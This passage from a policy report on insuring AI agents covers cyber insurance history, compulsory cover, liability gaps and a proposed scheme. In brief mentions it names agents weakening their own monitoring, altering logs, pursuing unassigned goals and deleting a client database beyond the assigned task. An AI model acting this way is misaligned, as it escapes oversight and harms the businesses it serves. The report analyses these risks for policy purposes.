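- The investment firm Euler ILS gave a range of $100 million to $1 billion, as Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reported.

These estimates differ by a factor of ten, even though the event was already over. Part of the uncertainty comes from policy terms. Recamara (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*, explains that payment would depend on waiting periods (how long a service must be down before cover starts) and on whether a policy covers failures that nobody caused deliberately. An outage is also easier to insure than a shared failure in which agents keep running, because running agents can make harmful mistakes, such as paying the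 wrong supplier.

### What ransomware did to cyber premiums

Cyber insurance is the closest historical test for agent insurance, because its customers also face attackers, shared software and fast change. It has far more data than agent insurance does. American insurers received nearly 50,000 cyber claims in 2024, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

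From 2019, ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, became more frequent and more expensive. Insurers raised their prices sharply. The last column of the table shows the premiums of US-based insurers divided by their number of policies. The other columns also include foreign insurers that sell in the American market.

| Year | US cyber premiums | Change | Average premium per policy |
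|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.1 billion | +21% | $685 |
| 2021 | $6.5 billion | +61% | $1,288 |
| 2022 | $9.7 billion | +48% | $1,856 |
| 2023 | $9.8 billion | +2% | $1,659 |
| 2024 | $9.1 billion | −7% | $1,621 |

The average premium rose 2.7-fold in two years. This average is a rough measure of price because it mixes large standalone policies with small additions to other policies. But the number of policies fell slightly meanwhile, so new customers do not explain the growth.

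Prices then fell while claims rose. In 2024 the number of claims rose by almost 40% and total premiums fell. *Best's Market Segment Report*, from the rating agency AM Best, attributed the drop in premiums more to price cuts than to changes in exposure. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, although the loss ratio had reached 53% in 2025, its first time above 50% since the ransomware surge. Prices also fell in Britain, where the largest cuts, of up to 19%, went to companies with revenue between £1 billion and £5 billion, a Marsh executive told S&P Global. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's saw premiums still falling in September as AI-assisted attacks accelerated.

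Some of the price cuts were reasonable. The American Academy of Actuaries puts average loss ratios at 40% to 50% from 2022 to 2024, which left room for lower prices. Claims may also have become cheaper. The average ransom paid by clients of the broker Aon fell 77% in 2024. Even if claims become 40% more frequent, the pure premium falls by 16% if the average claim costs 40% less.

But competition probably pushed prices down as well, and an outsider could not have separated the two effects from premiums alone. An outsider who relied on the average premium in 2021 would have concluded that the risk had nearly doubled in a year. In 2025, prices would have led them to conclude that it was still falling, although the loss ratio was rising for the second year in a row.

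Individual insurers' results were just as hard to interpret. Among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in 2024, loss ratios ranged from 9% to 96%. That spread partly reflects luck and partly differences in customers. Only about a quarter of the claims that US-based insurers closed led to a payment, so the number of reported claims was a poor guide to the number of insured losses. Insurers of AI agents will have the same difficulties with much less data.

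### The precautions that insurers came to require

Insurers had more success changing what their customers did. Marsh identified 12 security controls, and a business that lacked any one of them risked being unable to buy cover. The controls included multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), tested backups, prompt software updates, staff training and software that monitors each device for signs of attack.

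Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should have required multifactor authentication before the ransomware surge, and that reinsurers could have pressed them to do so. While cover was cheap and plentiful, customers who disliked an insurer's security requirements could go to a competitor, so it was hard for insurers to insist on them until cover became scarce. This plausibly explains why the requirements came when they did, though nobody can test how much an earlier requirement would have helped.

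Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* tried to measure what the controls achieved. The study matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with claims and warnings of possible claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the likelihood of an event among firms without the control by the likelihood among firms with it. A result of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have an event.

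| Control | Ratio | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic enforcement of secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Testing staff with fake phishing emails each year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

Multifactor authentication had a ratio of 1.44 when firms used it for remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data. For administrator accounts alone, the ratio was 0.85, so firms that used it there were slightly more likely to have an event.

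These ratios show which firms had fewer events, but not necessarily why. The analysts considered each control separately, although a firm with one control often has several others. The 4% of firms that lacked automatic enforcement of secure settings may have been badly run in many ways. Fixing critical flaws quickly should help more than fixing high-severity flaws, which are less dangerous, but the ratio was higher for high-severity flaws. The few firms that fixed those within a week were probably careful about everything.

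A later Marsh study found smaller effects. According to TechIntelPro, firms with strong incident response plans were 13% less likely to have a serious event, and those with phishing-resistant multifactor authentication were 9% less likely. The earlier study's ratio of 1.44 corresponds to a reduction of 31%, though the comparison is loose because the two studies defined their controls differently. A control could also become less useful for telling firms apart once nearly all of them have it. Having a control on paper was not enough, and the Insurance Portal quotes the Marsh analysts on the importance of "comprehensive deployment and proper configuration".

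S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* attributes the cyber insurance market's profits partly to insurers' security requirements. It also warns that competition is leading some insurers to broaden their coverage of interruptions at customers' suppliers, so one supplier's failure could trigger claims on more policies. The record suggests that insurers of AI agents could identify useful precautions, such as approval limits and reliable logs, well before they could measure the risk. They could test each precaution by requiring it of randomly chosen groups of customers at different times, which cyber insurers do not appear to have done.

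### Losses too large for private insurers

Trout and colleagues divide AI catastrophes into two groups, with the line at about $50 billion in losses. The smaller catastrophes include failures that spread through shared suppliers, such as the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover part of such losses. The larger ones are what they call societal-scale risks, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon that AI helped design, or humans losing control of an advanced system. Weil and colleagues add the failure of an AI system that runs critical infrastructure, with damage in the hundreds of billions.

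An insurer can roughly price the smaller type. Suppose 900 of its 2,000 customers use the same model provider, and a two-day failure would cost the insurer $50,000 for each of them, or $45 million in total. If the insurer thinks such a failure happens once every 5 to 20 years, the expected annual loss is between $2.25 million and $9 million. That range is wide, but the insurer can count its exposed customers and correct the estimate after each new outage. A policy limit of, say, $100,000 per customer caps the loss if the outage lasts longer.

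None of this works for a societal catastrophe. The research firm GlobalData expects cyber premiums worldwide to reach $16.6 billion in 2026, so a $500 billion loss would equal about 30 years of premiums at that level. Insurers also pass much of their cyber risk to reinsurers, which received 50% to 65% of global cyber premiums in 2022, according to the NAIC. Five companies wrote about 62% of that reinsurance, so a large enough loss would fall on the same few reinsurers through many insurers at once.

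An insurer might still sell a policy with a $1 billion limit, but its price would reveal very little about the risk. The insurer would pay $1 billion whether the catastrophe cost society $50 billion or $5 trillion, so the premium could not reflect the difference. It would hardly reflect the probability either. Suppose the insurer sets aside the full $1 billion, as investors do when they buy a catastrophe bond and agree to lose their money if a specified disaster happens. At 8% a year, that capital costs $80 million regardless of how likely the catastrophe is.

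| Annual chance of catastrophe | Expected payment | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $81 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $80.01 million |

A hundredfold difference in the probability of a catastrophe changes the price by about 1%, which a small change in the return investors want would hide. Nobody could tell from a claims record which probability was right, because a decade without a catastrophe is almost equally likely under both. Insurance could not compensate anyone for human extinction, the worst outcome, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

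Nuclear power is the best evidence that underwriters can judge some rare risks well. Early insurers of American reactors had very little data and estimated about one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, while a government report at the time estimated one in 20,000. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. They credit the insurers' engineers and on-site inspections. But 100 reactors accumulate 400 reactor-years in four years, so the insurers would soon have learned if they were badly wrong. An underwriter who put the chance of a societal AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year could go a lifetime without learning whether that estimate was badly wrong.

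## Arguments over compulsory insurance and a responsible entity for AI agents

A government could make insurance compulsory for AI agents before insurers can measure the risk well, because the main purpose of compulsory cover is to pay victims. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The proposal never became law, but legal scholars have debated the idea since, usually with motor insurance as their model. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, consider the proposal far too broad. Lior (2022), in *Insuring AI*, prefers to extend the insurance businesses already hold. Weil and colleagues favour a mandate for certain uses of AI, and think the case for one is stronger for agents than for automated vehicles.

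### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a software company with $2 million in assets sells an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing other people a $20 million loss. A safeguard costing $60,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $100,000 of expected harm a year (0.5% × $20 million), which is more than it costs. But the company would be bankrupt after paying $2 million, so the safeguard would save it only $10,000 a year (0.5% × $2 million), and the company has no financial reason to buy it.

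If the law required $20 million of cover, and the insurer could see whether the safeguard was in place, the pure premium would fall from $200,000 to $100,000 and the company would buy the safeguard. A requirement of $5 million, the amount California sets for automated vehicle companies, would not be enough. The safeguard would then save $25,000 in premiums and $10,000 of the company's own expected losses, which together are less than the safeguard costs. The company would buy it only if the requirement were at least $10 million.

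The company would probably not buy that much cover by choice, because insuring the whole loss costs at least $200,000 a year, while its own expected loss is only $20,000. Without insurance, the victims would be $18 million short.

Faure and Li see the risk of insolvency as the main reason to make insurance compulsory, and they want evidence of that risk for each type of AI. The European Parliament's "high-risk" label was a poor guide to it. European regulators class recruitment software as high-risk because it can treat applicants unfairly, but unfair rejections are unlikely to bankrupt an employer.

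Weil and colleagues see less need to require insurance from vehicle manufacturers, which can usually pay for crashes themselves, than from agent developers, whose losses could vary much more. General Motors could afford Cruise's reported settlement, which fits their point about manufacturers. But because it could pay, the vehicle record cannot show whether compulsory insurance would make a poorly funded operator more careful.

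Another argument for compulsion is adverse selection, which Faure and Li warn can make a risk uninsurable. A mandate would counter this by bringing in careful firms as well as risky ones. It could also improve the data. Waymo chose to publish its claims data and most of its rivals did not, but if insurance were compulsory, insurers would hold records on both good and bad operators.

### What a mandate could get wrong

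Compulsory insurance can also make companies less careful. If the insurer in the example could not tell whether the company had the safeguard, it would charge the same premium either way. The company would then save nothing by paying for the safeguard, whereas without insurance it would have saved $10,000. Faure and Li expect insurers to find it very costly to observe how a policyholder runs its AI. Telematics solved much of this problem for motor insurers, and traces might do the same for insurers of AI agents, but only if the insurers can read them.

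A mandate also gives insurers a veto, because an agent that no insurer will cover cannot legally operate. Faure and Li, who say this would turn insurers into "de facto licensors of AI", would let firms offer other security, such as a bank guarantee, a bond or their own reserves. BP, for example, had no insurance cover for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and still paid enormous damages. Shipowners share liability risks through mutual associations, whose members have reason to monitor one another.

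California's rule for automated vehicles allows similar alternatives, but self-insured firms pay no premium that outsiders could study. To measure the risk, a government would have to make those firms report the same claims and task counts as insurers.

Faure and Li would also wait until enough cover was on sale before making insurance compulsory. Standalone policies for AI currently have limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think large businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on data and standards. Governments that extended motor insurance to automated vehicles could rely on a mature market. Cyber insurance shows the danger of requiring cover before a market matures. If the law had required American businesses to hold cyber insurance in 2020, they would have had to accept a 2.7-fold rise in the average premium over the next two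 years.

Lior's approach avoids some of these difficulties. She would keep existing compulsory insurance in force when AI takes over the insured activity, roughly as Britain did for cars in 2018. She would add new mandates only for especially dangerous but essential activities or where the market fails, so a robot vacuum cleaner would not need a policy. But Lior expected insurers to adapt their existing policies to AI, and many have since excluded it. Her approach would now need a rule like the one in the 2018 Act, which stops motor insurers from using policy wording to reduce what they owe victims.

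### When nobody is clearly liable

If courts seldom held anyone responsible for agents' mistakes, compulsory liability cover would be cheap and claims would be rare, however much harm agents did. An outsider could easily mistake the low premiums and few claims for evidence that agents were safe. Britain avoided this problem for automated vehicles by making the insurer directly liable, with no need to prove fault.

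American victims of an agent's mistake have several possible legal claims, and Weil and colleagues find a weakness in each:

- **Negligence:** the victim must show that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm, which is difficult while nobody knows how to make agents reliable.
- **Products liability:** this applies to sellers of products, so a company that supplies its agent as a service may escape it.
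- **Abnormally dangerous activities:** people who use explosives are liable without fault, but courts have not treated software development in this way.
- **Employer's liability:** an employer answers for an employee's wrongs, but no court has held that software can commit one.

The last claim has another gap. An employer is generally not liable for harm an employee causes after abandoning the job to pursue his own ends. Weil and colleagues think the same exception would probably protect a company whose agent began pursuing goals nobody had given it. Victims might go unpaid after the kind of failure that most worries safety researchers.

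American politicians disagree about whether to change the law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But she found few precedents on who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be.

Members of Congress have put forward several AI liability proposals, but none has passed. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures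 would take 18 months to start. Neither the article's summary of the act nor the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions a duty to insure.

State law may continue to vary. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have created a duty of care for AI companies and overridden state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act would leave states free to adopt stronger protections, so an insurer might have to price the same agent differently in each state.

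The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive leaves out many of the losses that businesses fear from agents. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects, including those introduced by their updates, without proof of carelessness. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. But only individuals can claim, for losses such as family photographs destroyed by a defective agent. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a company could not claim for its customer records.

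A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault, by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume in some cases that the fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps and the case for a new law with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

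### One deleted database and four possible payers

Suppose a bookkeeping firm subscribes to an agent from a small software company, which built it on a large developer's model. An employee asks the agent to clear out old test files. The agent instead deletes a client's live database, and the client loses $600,000. The law could make any of four parties responsible for the agent.

| Responsible entity | Assets | How it could have prevented the loss |
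|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Billions of dollars | Train the model to check before deleting |
| Builder of the agent | $1 million | Require confirmation, and keep deleted files for 30 days |
| Bookkeeping firm | $300,000 | Withhold permission to delete, and keep backups |
| Employee | $20,000 | Give a clearer instruction |

The model developer could easily pay the client, and an improvement to its model would protect every business that uses it. The bills in Congress focus on developers. Weil and colleagues think courts would be most likely to hold the developer responsible while agents are new and their users inexperienced. But the developer did not decide that this agent could delete client records. If it paid for all such losses, it would probably spread the cost across all its customers, and a firm without backups might pay no more than a careful one.

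The builder is more like Britain's ASDE. It chooses the model, decides which actions need confirmation, issues updates and can count tasks across all its customers. A small builder could pay for one deleted database, but if a bad update deleted ten, it would owe $6 million and go bankrupt. The judgment-proof argument for compulsory cover therefore applies strongly to small builders.

The bookkeeping firm resembles the keeper of a German car. It decided what the agent could do and should have kept backups. The client already has a contract with the firm, whose professional liability policy may pay unless it excludes AI. If the policy doesn't pay, the client would recover at most half its loss. The firm might then try to reclaim the money from the builder, but its subscription contract might cap the builder's liability at one year's fees, say $12,000.

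The employee has the least money and no control over how the agent works. British law protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an automated car drives, and similar reasoning would protect the employee. Weil and colleagues expect liability to shift towards users as they become more sophisticated. This would make sense for a company running hundreds of agents, but not for a clerk. Lior would place the main burden of buying insurance on the companies that make or distribute AI. She notes that cyber insurance is bought by the businesses that use software, even though its producers have more power to reduce the risk.

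The builder is therefore the best choice for the responsible entity, as long as its insurer can recover from the others. If the bookkeeping firm had switched off the confirmation step, the insurer would pay the client and then pursue the firm, much as a British motor insurer can pursue an owner who tampered with a car's software. If the model developer had caused the failure, the insurer would pursue it instead. But an insurer that inherits only the victim's rights, as in Britain, might recover nothing, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract. Lawmakers would therefore have to create a right of recovery that the companies' contracts could not remove.

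### Open-weight models and agents that cross borders

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer can't see how people use the copies, and can't correct or withdraw them. Requiring the developer to insure every use would be close to banning open release. It works better to make the builder responsible, because the builder is the company that connects the model to a payment system and sells the result, wherever the model came from. The EU directive similarly exempts free, open-source software that its author supplies outside any business. A company that includes the software in a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

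A criminal who builds his own agent will not buy insurance. Weil and colleagues expect mandates to be hard to enforce against people who misuse AI, especially those using open-weight models. Motorists' premiums fund compensation for people hit by uninsured drivers, and Faure and Li suggest a guarantee fund for cases where nobody can identify which AI system caused the damage. But one criminal could run thousands of agents and cause thousands of losses in a day, which uninsured drivers rarely do. A fund for agents would therefore need a limit on what it pays, and could reasonably leave deliberate attacks to cyber insurance.

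Borders create a similar problem. A car has to be in Britain to hit someone there, and the police can stop it, but an agent on a server abroad can delete a British firm's files. Under the Green Card system for foreign cars, a bureau in the country of the crash pays the victim and recovers the money from the visitor's insurer. That system depends on registration plates and cooperation between national bureaux, and neither exists for agents. A government could instead regulate the firms within its reach, for example by requiring a bookkeeper to use only agents that their builders have registered and insured. The EU directive similarly makes importers liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU.

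### Nuclear liability and losses beyond private insurance

Nuclear power is the main precedent for compulsory cover of very large losses. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without fault and victims generally can't sue its suppliers, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Faure and Li note that operators must hold insurance or other financial security up to the limit of their liability.

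The United States has a similar system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, although the operator's cover there also protects other parties who may be liable. Compensation comes from several layers:

1. Each plant carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this adds roughly $15 billion.
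3. Beyond that, the industry's liability ends, and Congress decides whether and how to compensate the remaining victims.

Channelling makes claims simpler and saves each supplier from buying separate cover for the same accident. The pool also gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at other plants. But a supplier that victims cannot sue has less reason to be careful. If a law for agents copied channelling in full, model developers could leave builders to pay for faults in their models. British vehicle law is a better guide because it preserves the insurer's right of recovery.

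The cap also recreates part of the judgment-proof problem by law, because reactor owners don't pay for damage above it. Faure and Li point out that a government can limit how much insurance a firm must buy without limiting what the firm owes.

Trout and colleagues suggest covering AI catastrophes through a mutual insurer owned by the leading model developers, along with catastrophe bonds and government backstops. A mutual might know more about the technology than an outside insurer, but it would have few members. If five developers each pledged $2 billion, it could pay $10 billion, less than the American nuclear pool and far below the losses Trout and colleagues fear. The same disaster could also ruin several members at once.

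That leaves the government as the insurer of last resort. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which held up construction projects and air travel. Trout and colleagues warn that a similar withdrawal after an AI disaster could turn $100 billion of direct damage into trillions of dollars of lost output. A backstop agreed beforehand could prevent that, but developers would be less careful if taxpayers covered the largest losses for free.

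One of Weil's co-authored proposals addresses this without insurance. Courts would add punitive damages when a small accident revealed the risk of an uninsurable one. Suppose an agent causes $1 million of damage to a power company, and the court finds a 1% chance that the same failure would have caused $10 billion. The court could add $100 million, which is the larger loss multiplied by its probability. The developer would then have a reason to prevent near misses. But the amount depends heavily on the court's estimate. If the court put the chance at 0.1%, the extra damages would be only $10 million.

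### The smallest scheme the vehicle record would support

Nobody has shown that compulsory insurance made automated vehicles safer, so a first scheme for agents should aim to pay victims and collect data. It should cover a type of work that insurers can count, such as the invoices that bookkeeping firms' agents pay from clients' accounts. Insurers could measure exposure by the number of invoices and use human bookkeepers as the baseline. The agent in the deleted database example would fall outside the scheme unless its builder removed its power to delete records permanently.

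The builder would register the agent and insure it. Clients who lost money would claim from the insurer. They would need to prove that the agent caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless. The insurer could then recover the payout from whoever was at fault.

| Part of the scheme | What it would measure | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded class of agents | Errors per invoice, compared with human bookkeepers | Builders add new tasks, or customers split invoices and distort the count |
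| Named entity | Which versions are in use, and how many invoices each one pays | Shell companies, foreign builders, or model changes the builder doesn't know about |
| Insurer that pays first | Frequency and severity of claims, whoever was at fault | Insurers refuse cover, or victims never notice their losses |
| Required logs | What the agent did, in uneventful tasks as well as failures | The agent or its owner alters the logs, or client confidentiality blocks access |
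| Separate investigator | Causes of failures, including near misses | Firms stay silent, or too many incidents occur to investigate |

The logs should go further than the British plans for vehicle data, which would help insurers settle claims but not set prices. Insurers would need monthly counts of invoices for each software version, and full traces of tasks that led to claims and of a random sample of other tasks. The builder would have to store the logs where the agent could not change them, since OpenAI's agents have weakened their own monitoring. If a log were missing, the law could presume that the agent caused the loss, both in the client's claim and in the insurer's recovery.

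The investigator would publish the causes of failures but have no power to punish, as Britain intends for automated vehicles. A separate regulator would penalise firms that hid or misreported incidents.

Suppose the agents of 20 participating builders together pay 50 million invoices a year, and one invoice in 100,000 leads to a claim. The class would produce 500 claims in its first year, enough to estimate its average claim frequency to within about 7% at 90% confidence if the claims were independent. A typical builder would have only 25 claims, with a margin of about 33%. The scheme could estimate the claim frequency of the class fairly soon but would take much longer to show which builders were safer.

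A compulsory insurance limit could be set at the largest loss an agent could cause. If each agent could send at most $200,000 from a client's account before somebody checked it, $200,000 of cover per client would pay for the largest direct loss. But if one fault hit all of a builder's 1,000 clients before the next check, the total would be $200 million, four times the largest limit now on sale. Builders would have to release updates to a few clients at a time, and the scheme would need a shared fund to pay for losses from faults that this precaution didn't catch.
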